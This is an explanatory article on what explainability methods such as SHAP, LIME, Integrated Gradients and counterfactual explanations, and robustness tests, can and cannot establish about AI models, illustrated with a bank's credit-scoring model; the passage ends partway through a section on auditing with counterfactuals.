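# What explainability and robustness testing can establish about AI behaviour in organisations

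## Claims about an AI system and the evidence for them

Explainability methods and robustness tests are two ways to find out how an artificial intelligence (AI) system behaves. Analysts use explainability methods to produce an account of why a system gave a certain output, or of how it works in general. They use robustness tests to check whether the system still behaves acceptably when its inputs or working conditions change. Organisations that use AI to lend, hire, insure or advise rely on both when regulators, customers or courts ask them to show that their systems are fair, transparent and accountable.

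According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), Better Markets, a US group that campaigns for tighter financial regulation, called in November 2026 for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision that involves AI and for independent audits of lending models. Explanations and audits provide different evidence, and neither supports every claim a lender might want to make. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a study of papers from AI ethics and AI safety, found a similar concern among researchers. About three quarters of the papers from each field included the theme that safety claims must earn "evidential authority".

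### The model and the system around it

A trained model is a function, f(x₁, x₂, …, x_d) = s, where each x is a feature (an input that describes the case) and s is the output. US bank regulators similarly define a model as a complex quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). A training algorithm produces the function by adjusting the model's internal numbers, often called weights, until the outputs fit past cases whose results the developers already know.

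Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate the probability that an applicant for a consumer loan will default. The model uses the applicant's income, existing debts, missed payments, time in the current job and other features. The bank refuses anyone whose estimate exceeds 8%. One applicant has an income of €32,000, debts of €12,000 and two missed payments in the past year. Her estimate is 11%, so the bank refuses her.

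Real lenders work in roughly this way. In 2025 the European Central Bank (ECB) held workshops with 13 banks that it supervises, ten of which used AI for credit scoring. By the banks' own accounts, summarised in the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), the models mostly came from in-house teams and supported human decisions, although banks often automated small retail loans. No bank used generative AI for scoring. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that most used models built from decision trees, but warns against generalising from so small a sample. None of the 13 let a model keep learning after deployment, so a tester can examine the same fixed model that will score later applicants.

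The applicant's outcome depends not only on the function but also on the data feed that fetches her payment record, the software that applies the 8% cutoff, the cloud service that hosts the model and the staff who handle appeals. If the data feed fills in a missing income as zero, the bank may refuse a creditworthy person even when the model computes exactly what its developers intended. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, call the whole arrangement an AI-enabled system and note that failures can come from interactions between its components. The Federal Reserve also warns that even a sound and accurate model carries high risk when a bank misapplies it, for instance by using a consumer model to score small businesses.

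### Kinds of claim

People make at least six kinds of claim about a system like the bank's, and evidence that settles one may be useless for another.

| Claim | Example from the bank | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| A behaviour can occur | "The model can rate an applicant as riskier when only her income rises." | One such case |
| A behaviour never occurs | "The model never rates an applicant as riskier when only her income rises." | An argument that covers every possible applicant |
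| A behaviour occurs at a certain rate | "Of the borrowers the model rates below 3%, about 2 in 100 default." | A representative sample with known outcomes |
| One person's result would have differed | "She would have got the loan with €3,000 more income." | A rerun of the model, or causal evidence about the world |
| An output arose for a certain reason | "The two missed payments drove her score." | Evidence about the computation behind the score |
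| A finding holds for the system in use | "What the bank found in its March tests is true of the system today." | Records of versions, data and changes, and monitoring |

It is much easier to prove that an AI system can behave in a certain way than to prove that it never does. Suppose a bank's model rates one application as riskier than another that is identical except for a lower income. That single pair proves that the fault can occur and refutes the claim that it never does. A thousand pairs without the fault would not prove that claim, since the next pair might show it. A counterexample must also fall within the claim. An application with a negative income would refute little if the bank's software rejects such forms before they reach the model.

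The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gave the classic statement of this asymmetry in *Notes on Structured Programming*. He described a circuit on his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. Dijkstra concluded that testing can be used to reveal bugs "but never to show their absence". Testing the bank's model exhaustively would take even longer. If the model had twenty features and the bank rounded each to ten values, there would be 10²⁰ possible applicants, and a computer that scored a million of them per second would need about three million years.

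The same reasoning applies to AI systems' capabilities. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on these capabilities but not upper bounds. An evaluator who sees a system complete a task knows that it can, but one who sees it fail may simply have tried the wrong approach.

Hillel Wayne's *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* describes several exceptions to Dijkstra's rule. A tester can try every input when the set is small enough. A tester can also divide the inputs into classes, prove that a function which is right for one member of a class is right for all of them, and then test one member from each. This second method suits a single decision tree, which sorts applicants by yes-or-no questions, such as whether income exceeds €30,000, and gives the same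 output to everybody who ends on the same branch. A tree with fifty end branches therefore needs only fifty checks. But many credit models add up the outputs of hundreds of trees, and the combinations soon become too many to list. Wayne also cautions that a proof establishes that a program conforms to its specification, which may itself be wrong or incomplete. For example, a proof that higher income never raises the estimated risk would not show whether the bank's model had other faults.

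### Rates, reasons and alternatives

Tests do much better with claims about how often something happens. Suppose a failure has a true rate of p, and a tester draws n cases independently and at random. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, which for large n is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 95% confidence, 29 cases without a failure put the rate below 10%, 299 put it below 1%, and 2,995 put it below 0.1%. If the bank checks 3,000 random applications for mismatched payment records and finds none, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000. At 200,000 applications a year, the bank would then judge about 200 people on somebody else's record.

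The arithmetic depends on the sample and on whether the tester can recognise a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who assess the safety of medical treatments, recommends applying the rule of three to trials that found no harm and asking how thoroughly and for how long the investigators looked. Both questions also apply to lending. A bank learns little from a count of zero if it samples only from applicants who complained, or if its reviewers would not recognise a mismatched record.

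A claim about what would have happened to one person can be about the model or about the person's life, and the two are easy to confuse. "She would have got the loan with €3,000 more income" may mean that the model's output falls below 8% when her income is raised by that amount and every other feature stays the same. Anyone who can run the model can check this with a single query. The sentence may also be about the applicant's life, in which a better-paid job could have changed her debts and payment record too. Querying the model cannot establish that, and the bank cannot observe whether she would have repaid, because it never made the loan. Randomised trials, in which researchers assign people to different treatments by chance, give causal evidence, but as an average over a group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends wording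 such as "caused an average change", together with a statement of the treatment and the study period.

Claims about why a system produced an output are even harder to establish, because different computations can produce the same outputs. Two credit-scoring models might give every past applicant identical scores even though one uses missed payments and the other uses postcodes that happen to correlate with them. A tester who compared only those scores would find no difference, but the models would give different scores to a new applicant who had no missed payments and lived in a postcode where they were common.

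A finding may no longer hold for the system in use. The bank may have retrained its model since March, changed a data supplier or moved the cutoff, and its applicants may have changed even if the bank did nothing. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes labelling every piece of evidence with the exact configuration it came from, the components it depends on and an expiry date, so that a change invalidates only the evidence it affects. Srivastava has not yet validated the scheme in practice, but the problem it addresses is common. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, even a well-run trial does not by itself justify conclusions about other populations, organisations or versions of the system.

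### Explanations, tests and audits

In this field, an explanation is an account of why a model gives its outputs. A local explanation covers one output, such as the refused applicant's 11%, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole, such as which features matter most across all applicants. Either kind is faithful if it matches what produced the output, and an explanation can be clear and convincing without being faithful. Most of the banks in the ECB's workshops said they could explain in detail how their systems reach decisions, but they had no common understanding of what explainability means.

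A robustness test checks whether a system, or one of its components, still behaves in a specified, acceptable way under defined changes. The bank might add small errors to its income figures, or feed in applications from a recession year, and check whether the model's error rate stays below a limit the bank set beforehand. The result is evidence for or against a robustness claim, which has to name the system, the behaviour, the changes and the standard of success.

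An audit is broader than tests and explanations, which are among the evidence an auditor weighs. Owotogbe and colleagues define an audit as a systematic assessment of a system, its development or its use against specified technical, organisational, legal or ethical criteria. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) distinguishes auditors by their relation to the organisation. Internal auditors belong to it, external auditors work for it under contract, and third-party auditors, such as regulators, journalists and non-profit groups, do neither.

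*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) addresses how to reason from evidence to a conclusion in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. The reasoning is deductive for claims about controls that contain the system, causal for claims about hazards that testers discover, and statistical for claims about the remaining uncertainty.

### What an auditor can see

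What an auditor can establish depends on their access to the system. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's weights and internal computations, and white-box access adds all of them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) also describes outside-the-box access, which covers information about how people built and use the system: source code, training data, documentation, deployment details and the results of internal tests. At the bank, this would include the minutes of the meeting that approved the 8% cutoff and the logs of individual decisions.

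Cen and Alur argue that black-box access is the least an auditor should have. An auditor cannot tell how a system behaves from its training data alone, because the same data can yield many different models. The same is true of a description of the training procedure, or of the model's architecture without its weights. By querying the trained model, an auditor tests the model that will actually make predictions. Queries also reveal few trade secrets, and an auditor can use the same procedure on models with quite different designs.

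Casper and colleagues stress that a finite number of queries guarantees nothing about a black box without further assumptions, which is the same point Dijkstra made. With white-box access, an auditor can use the model's internals to search for failures far more efficiently and to look for evidence that a certain failure is absent. Cen and Alur also hold that some audits need more than queries, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. An auditor can show that the bank's model can penalise a higher income just by querying it, but will want to examine the model's trees to support a claim that it never does.

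*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) ties the confidence an audit can offer about companies building the most advanced AI to all these kinds of access. The second of its four assurance levels already calls for grey-box access, samples of training and testing logs, extensive internal documents and staff interviews. A bank may not get that much access from its own supplier. The Federal Reserve notes that vendors may withhold a model's code, data or methodology, but it still expects the bank to validate the product.

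### Fairness, transparency and accountability

A system is fair to the extent that it avoids unjustified differences in outcome between people or groups. To support a claim of fairness, the bank needs statistics such as the approval rates for women and men, and sometimes claims about what would have happened to a particular applicant if she had been a man. It also has to judge which differences are justified, because measurements can't determine that.

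Transparency means that people with a stake in the system can get accurate information about how it works and how it reached its decisions. This information must include claims about the reasons for those decisions, backed by faithful explanations, and facts about the system, such as what data it uses and whether a person reviews the result.

Accountability means that identifiable people answer for what the system does, and bear consequences if they cannot justify it. It requires claims about the system in use and the conduct of those in charge. Cen and Alur point out that much of US law takes intent into account, but nobody can learn the developers' process and reasoning from a trained model. That evidence has to come from documents and logs. Someone investigating the refusal of the applicant with two missed payments would want to know which version of the model scored her, who chose the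 8% cutoff, and whether any employee had the authority to overrule the result. At some of the banks in the ECB's workshops, the "human in the loop" only explained the decision to customers who asked.

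## How feature attribution scores the inputs to a decision

A feature attribution explains one output by giving each feature a number for its contribution. If the average estimated risk of default among all applicants is 5%, an attribution for the applicant whose estimate was 11% might add 4 percentage points for her two missed payments, add 3 for her debts and subtract 1 for her income, which accounts for the 6-point difference. The bank can use these contributions when it tells her why it refused the loan, and its developers can use them to look for faults in the model.

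The best-known attribution methods produce post-hoc explanations, which analysts compute after training, using separate software and without changing the model. These methods include gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP. They often give different numbers for the same decision, mainly because they measure different things.

### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

The gradient of an output with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay the same. If another €100 of debt would raise the applicant's estimate by 0.02 percentage points, the gradient is 0.0002 percentage points per euro. Analysts often multiply the gradient by the feature's value to get the feature's contribution, so her debts of €12,000 would contribute 2.4 percentage points.

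Gradients can mislead because they reflect only small changes around a case. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, although nothing else could have raised the output. Gradients are even less useful for models built from decision trees, which most of the banks in the ECB's workshops used for credit scoring. The output of such a model changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

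Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients as a remedy. The analyst chooses a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information, and moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual case x. The software computes the gradient at many points along the way, averages it, and multiplies the average by the total change in the feature:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

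In the example with the flat function and a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 1/2 and the input changed by 2, so the input's contribution is 1/2 × 2 = 1, which is the whole change in the output. With several features, the contributions always add up to the difference between the outputs for the case and the baseline, a property called completeness.

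A black picture is a natural baseline for an image classifier, but a loan application has no obvious baseline. A form with zero income and zero debts describes a very unusual applicant, and a bank that used its average applicant instead would get different scores. Integrated Gradients also needs a function without jumps, so it suits neural networks better than decision trees. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that it was the only method of its type with certain desirable properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to those uniqueness claims, but that four other sets of properties do uniquely identify the method.

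### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, works with any model and needs only black-box access. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin designed it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) to approximate a complicated model with a simple one near a single case. At the bank, the software would make thousands of altered copies of the application and run each one through the model to get a score. It would weight each copy by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original, and fit a linear model with only a few features to the weighted scores. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions.

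The analyst chooses how to alter the features, how many copies to make, how many features to keep and how large to make σ, which sets the size of the neighbourhood. With a small σ only close copies count, and with a large one the coefficients average over much of the model's range. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case, no linear explanation may be faithful. They add that the analyst can measure how well the linear model fits and report this to the user.

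Attributions can help developers find faults in a model. One classifier sorted online posts about Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on posts that were not in its training data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. Even a rough attribution is valuable when it leads developers to a fault like this, because they can confirm the fault by removing the word and running the classifier again.

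### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) on the Shapley value, a 1953 rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants. SHAP treats the features as the participants and the model's output as the proceeds.

To apply the rule, an analyst needs a value function v(S), which specifies what the output would be if only the features in a set S were available. In the most common version, the software keeps the applicant's own values for the features in S and fills in the rest from background data, a collection of comparison cases. It then averages the model's outputs:

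v(S) = E[f(x_S, Z_R)]

Here x_S stands for the applicant's values, and Z_R for the remaining features of a randomly chosen background case. SHAP then adds the features one at a time, notes how much each one changes the value, and averages the change over every possible order. For feature i out of d features, this gives

φᵢ = Σ (|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!) × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

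Suppose a loan score is 1 if an applicant's income and credit history are both good, and 0 otherwise. Half of all applicants have a good income and half have a good credit history, independently of each other. For an applicant with both, v is 1/4 when neither feature is available, which is the average score of all applicants. When only her income is available, v is 1/2, because half of the background cases have a good credit history. It is also 1/2 when only her credit history is available, and 1 when both are.

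If income comes first in the order, it raises the value from 1/4 to 1/2, a gain of 1/4. If it comes second, it raises the value from 1/2 to 1, a gain of 1/2. Income's average gain is 3/8. Credit history also gets 3/8 by the same reasoning. The two add up to 3/4, the difference between her score of 1 and the average score of 1/4.

The arithmetic is simpler for a model that just adds up weighted features, because each feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. If each missed payment added 2.5 points to the estimated risk and the average applicant had missed 0.4 payments, the refused applicant's two missed payments would contribute 2.5 × (2 − 0.4) = 4 points.

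Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. The contributions and the base value add up to the output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's contribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature matters at least as much as before in every combination. But the proof takes the value function as given, and people can reasonably disagree about whether to average over orders at all. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a score equal to the lower of two ratings, with a baseline of zero for both. If the ratings are 1 and 3, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the rating of 1 because it limits the score, while averaging over orders gives each rating half. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring either answer "somewhat subjective".

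The exact calculation soon requires too much computation as the number of features grows. With 20 features, scoring each one involves 2¹⁹, or 524,288, sets S, and every set requires an average over the background data. Kernel SHAP, the version for black-box models, uses only a sample of the sets. It fits a weighted linear model as LIME does, but with weights that Lundberg and Lee derived to reproduce the Shapley values. For models built from decision trees, TreeSHAP uses the trees' structure to avoid this sampling.

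### The choice of background data

The numbers in the loan example depend on the background data. Here are the contributions for the same applicant and the same scoring rule with four different comparison groups:

| Background data | Average score | Income | Credit history |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Applicants with a good income | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Refused applicants | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
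| Accepted applicants | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Every row is correct. Her income explains nothing when she is compared with other people who have a good income, and neither feature distinguishes her from the other accepted applicants. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, therefore treat the background data as part of the definition of what SHAP measures. If a bank reports that income contributed 3/8 without naming the comparison group, nobody can interpret the figure. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, propose a ten-item checklist for stating the assumptions behind published attributions.

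### Correlated features

Income and credit history were independent in the example, but many features in real loan applications are correlated. For instance, people with larger loans make larger monthly repayments. When SHAP fills in features from background cases, it may combine one person's small loan with another person's large repayment. The training data contains few or no such applicants, so the model's output for them may be arbitrary, but SHAP still includes that output in its average.

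Partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average output varies with one feature, have the same problem. To plot the point for an income of €30,000, an analyst sets every applicant's income to €30,000, leaves their other features unchanged and averages the scores. Huang and Hooker, who study insurance pricing, note that a plot for driver age includes combinations such as a young driver with decades of driving history. They also found that a company can exploit these unrealistic cases to make a plot look neutral. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026), Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues make a similar objection to importance scores that come from shuffling one feature's values among all the cases.

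One alternative is conditional SHAP, which fills in the missing features only from people who resemble the applicant on the available ones. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP this way and assumed that features were independent as a simplification. Conditional SHAP avoids unrealistic combinations, but the analyst has to estimate how all the features vary together, which is difficult when there are many of them.

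Conditional SHAP can give credit to a feature that the model does not use. Suppose that a model scores applicants 1 if they have a good income and 0 otherwise, and that the applicants with a good income are exactly those with a good credit history. Half of all applicants have both. For an applicant with both, the common form of SHAP gives income 1/2 and credit history 0. Conditional SHAP gives each feature 1/4, because knowing either one is enough to predict the score. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two versions agree only when features are independent. The common form is better for finding out how the model uses its inputs, and the conditional form is better for finding out how the inputs help predict the score.

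*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) proposed accumulated local effects as an alternative to partial dependence. To measure the effect of income, for example, the analyst divides incomes into narrow bands. For each applicant who earns between €30,000 and €32,000, the software computes the model's score at both of those incomes, with everything else unchanged, and then averages the differences across applicants. It adds up the averages from band to band to draw a curve. Nobody's income moves far from its real value, so the model rarely has to score an implausible applicant. Taking differences also helps to separate the effect of income from the effects of features correlated with it, which a plot of the average score at each income level would mix together.

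However, the curve depends on how wide the bands are, and each band needs enough people. If two features almost always move together, the method cannot separate them either. Accumulated local effects describe the model's behaviour across a population, so the bank could not use them to divide up one applicant's 11%.

Cickovic and Serafino (2026), two members of the Bank of England's model review division, measured how much correlation between features affects attribution rankings. Their post, *Explainability in machine learning*, appeared on the blog where the Bank's staff publish their own views. They generated two artificial datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features, in which the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus random noise. The features were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20. The researchers trained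 four kinds of model on each dataset, ranked the features with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots and shuffling, and compared the results with the ranking of the true weights. They repeated this 500 times.

The rank correlation between the estimated and true rankings was close to 1 when features were independent. When features were correlated, the median rank correlation typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and it was negative in some runs. Features among the three most important sometimes dropped out of the estimated top ten.

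This is strong evidence against using attributions as a guide to what drives defaults in the world, but weaker evidence that attributions misdescribe models, because Cickovic and Serafino compared them with the process that generated the data. If a model relies mostly on one of two correlated features, an accurate account of that model will differ from the true weights in the data-generating process. Cickovic and Serafino suggest reporting a single contribution for each group of related features, such as all those about past credit behaviour. They consider two versions of SHAP largely impractical for routine use: conditional SHAP, and a causal version that requires a diagram of which features affect which.

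### Disagreement between methods

Data scientists often find that two methods explain the same prediction differently. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies, and 21 had often come across such disagreements. Most were concerned when methods differed on which features mattered most, how those features ranked, or whether a feature had raised or lowered the output. They did not mind if the scores differed, since the methods use different scales.

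Krishna and colleagues then applied six methods, including the four above, to models trained on four datasets. One dataset described 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features each. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for several defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods generally disagreed more on a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants with 20 features each. LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed much more closely on photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

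Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked how they would choose between them. In 86% of responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know. A bank whose analysts choose this way could give applicants whichever reasons the analysts prefer.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compares SHAP and LIME on a credit-risk model with 17 features. Eight features appeared in both methods' top ten, but LIME's top feature, whether the applicant owned a home outright, ranked eleventh under SHAP. The agreement between the two methods' rankings of the eight shared features was too weak to distinguish from chance, although eight features are too few for a sensitive test.

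Two methods can disagree without either having failed. Sarpong and Commey argue that methods often differ because they measure different quantities, as in the example with the two ratings. In that case, an analyst must specify what they want to know before deciding which method is right. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes instead training models so that explanation methods agree about them. Analysts would then not have to choose between methods, but two methods that agree can still both misdescribe the model.

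### Reruns and retraining

Even a single method can produce different attributions for the same applicant and the same model. Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP five times per case, each time with a new random sample of 100 background cases. For a neural network trained on data from 45,000 borrowers, the leading feature differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. The results were much steadier on the German loan data, where the usual leading feature came first in about 96–97% of runs. Explanations could be unstable even when the model's prediction was confident.

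More computation reduces this kind of noise but takes longer. One configuration with 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on a specialised processor, and five runs take five times as long. Hwang and colleagues also tried summarising the background data as a small number of typical cases. The results then varied little between runs, but they differed from those that used the full training data, which an analyst who checked only for repeatability would have missed. For the dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the top three features differed by more than a randomised reference level in 78% to 90% of comparisons.

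How the data is prepared also affects attribution scores. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, replaced exact ages with age bands while keeping the classifier fixed. In all six versions of the experiment, this changed SHAP's score for age by more than rerunning SHAP did. It changed LIME's score by more than rerunning LIME did in only two versions, partly because LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between runs. The overall ranking of features hardly changed.

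The bank will also retrain its model from time to time, and training usually involves some randomness. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) trained 100 models on the same data about 30,000 credit card accounts in Taiwan, changing only the random seed, the number that starts the random choices. The models performed almost equally well. SHAP ranked the credit limit first in 96 of them and second in the other four. The least important features were stable too, but one repayment indicator in the middle took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st.

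Stability also depends on the type of model. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compares the five most important features across 190 pairs of retrained models. The overlap, measured as shared features divided by all features in either list, averaged 0.80 and 0.76 for two kinds of tree model but only 0.38 for a neural network, which is between two and three shared features out of five. Overall rankings can also stay stable when the data changes. *CredWise* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.996 between a credit-risk model's SHAP rankings for 2017 and 2018, even though some features had shifted since the training period. But these rankings average over many borrowers, so they could hide large changes for individuals.

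Some instability is unavoidable when features are collinear, meaning that they carry nearly the same information. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose that two equally accurate models use two collinear features in opposite orders of importance. A complete ranking must place one feature above the other, and if it is faithful to each model, that order changes between them, so the ranking is not stable. Caraker and colleagues verified the proof with Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer.

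Caraker and colleagues also retrained models on 77 public datasets and found unstable feature rankings in 68% of them. In data on breast tumours, two measures of size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in the ranking in 48% of comparisons between models. Another pair with a correlation of 0.82 did so in only 2%, because one feature was clearly more important than the other. Some of the instability came from using different test cases for each model. When they used the same test cases for every model, the proportion of unstable pairs fell from 37% to 23%.

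Whether retraining or the explanation method causes more of the variation seems to depend on the data. For a neural network trained on the tumour dataset, which has only 569 cases, recomputing SHAP for one fixed model made 11% of feature pairs unstable, while retraining made 87% unstable. Hwang and colleagues likewise found that retraining generally mattered more on small datasets, but the choice of background sample mattered more on large ones.

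Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties between features the average cannot separate. On artificial data, this reduced swaps within groups of correlated features to below 1%, although the two tumour measures still swapped places about 30% of the time. The average helps a bank that wants to know which features tend to matter in models of this kind. It is less suitable for explaining why one applicant was refused, because only one model scored that applicant. That model's attribution can be perfectly accurate even if the next version would produce a different one.

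### An accounting of the gap from an average

A correctly computed SHAP attribution divides the gap between one output and an average among the input features. For the refused applicant, the full statement would be that this version of the model rated her 6 points above the average for a named group of applicants, and that under a stated rule for filling in missing features, her missed payments account for 4 of those points, her debts for 3 and her income for −1. Integrated Gradients instead divides the gap between her output and the output for a single baseline case. LIME's coefficients describe a fitted approximation of the model and need not add up to any such gap.

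These scores explain only one output. They do not show that missed payments cause people to default, and without further assumptions about the model, they may not support any conclusion about other applicants. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proves this second limit for SHAP and decision trees of unlimited depth.

An applicant also can't learn from a contribution what to change. Suppose someone applies under the simple loan rule with a poor income and a poor credit history. The score is 0, which is 1/4 below the average, and SHAP assigns −1/8 to each feature. A good income alone would leave the score at 0, so the −1/8 for income is not the amount the applicant would gain by earning more. The bank would have to score changed applications to find out that this applicant needs to improve both features.

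## Counterfactual explanations of a decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to a case that would have led the model to a different decision. For the applicant whom the bank refused, it might read: "You would have got the loan if your income had been €35,000 instead of €32,000." It names a specific change and the decision that would follow, which a feature attribution does not. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that organisations give people such explanations to help them understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next time. The organisation would not have to reveal how its model works internally.

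### The nearest change and other changes

Ideally, according to Wachter and colleagues, a counterfactual alters the case as little as possible. To find it, the software keeps the model's weights fixed and solves

arg min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the actual case, x′ is the changed case, y′ is the output the applicant wants, and d measures the distance between the two cases. The first term penalises an output that misses the target, and the second penalises large changes. The software raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to the target.

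Suppose that a model approves an applicant when 2 × income + savings reaches 10, in suitable units. An applicant with an income of 3 and savings of 2 scores 8, so the model refuses her. If d is the ordinary straight-line distance, the shortest way to an approval runs at right angles to the line where the score equals 10. In that direction, income rises by 2 for every 1 that savings rise, the same ratio as the model's weights. A step of that size adds 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 to the score. She needs 2 more points, or 0.4 of a step, so the nearest approved case has an income of 3.8 and savings of 2.4.

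Many other changes would also produce an approval:

| Change | New case | Straight-line distance | Sum of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income +0.8, savings +0.4 | (3.8, 2.4) | 0.89 | 1.2 |
| Income +1 | (4, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| Savings +2 | (3, 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Income +2, savings −1 | (5, 1) | 2.24 | 3 |

Günther and colleagues call any case that changes the decision a weak counterfactual, and the nearest such case a strong one. A strong counterfactual also shows that no smaller change would have changed the decision, which makes it far more informative about complex models. But practical software searches by rules of thumb, so the case it finds may not be the nearest.

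The nearest case depends on the measure of distance. It is (3.8, 2.4) by straight-line distance and (4, 2) by the sum of the changes. The second is easier to explain because only income changes. Wachter and colleagues recommend the sum, with each change divided by the feature's median absolute deviation, which measures how much the feature typically varies between people.

They showed why this matters with a neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average, entrance exam score and race. They asked what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. With plain straight-line distance, the answers included grade-point averages of 8.4 and −1.6, which no student could have. With the recommended distance, the answers changed only exam scores and, for black students, race.

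### What a checked counterfactual proves

If the bank changes only the applicant's income to €35,000, reruns the model and gets an approval, it has proved that the decision depends on her income. A counterfactual that changes several features proves that the decision depends on those features taken together, but some of the changes may be unnecessary. For example, a bank could change an applicant's income and postcode when changing the income alone would have been enough.

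The nearest counterfactual under the recommended distance can't contain an unnecessary change, because undoing that change would give an even nearer case with the same result. One black student's explanation was that an exam score of 33.5 and being white would have given an average prediction. If the search found the nearest case, race affected that prediction. The explanations for white students came from the same model, but none of them changed race. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that a counterfactual that leaves a protected attribute unchanged is not evidence that the attribute was irrelevant.

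A counterfactual also does not show that the applicant can make the change, or that her other features would stay the same if she did. For example, a better-paid job with a new employer would reset her time in the current job, and the bank might then refuse her again. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, note that counterfactuals often leave out such connections and do not specify how to act. Wachter and colleagues deliberately excluded causal relationships because accurate causal models are difficult to build and to explain to the public.

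A change can reverse a refusal without making someone a better borrower. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, looked for the smallest change to a single feature that would reverse a refusal in a dataset of German loan applicants. One applicant would have been approved if they had asked for a loan of 1,382 instead of 1,344, though borrowing 38 more does not make anyone more likely to repay. This was the most extreme case they found, and it came from a decision tree they had allowed to grow without limit. The tree was 68% accurate, while approving every applicant would have been about 70% accurate. The example shows that absurd advice can occur, but not that it is common in models a bank would use.

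### Fewer queries for an auditor

The nearest counterfactual reveals the ratio of a linear model's weights, so it can save an auditor a lot of work. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studied how many queries an auditor needs to find out whether a feature matters to a hidden model. It counts a feature as mattering if two cases that differ only in that feature can get different decisions.

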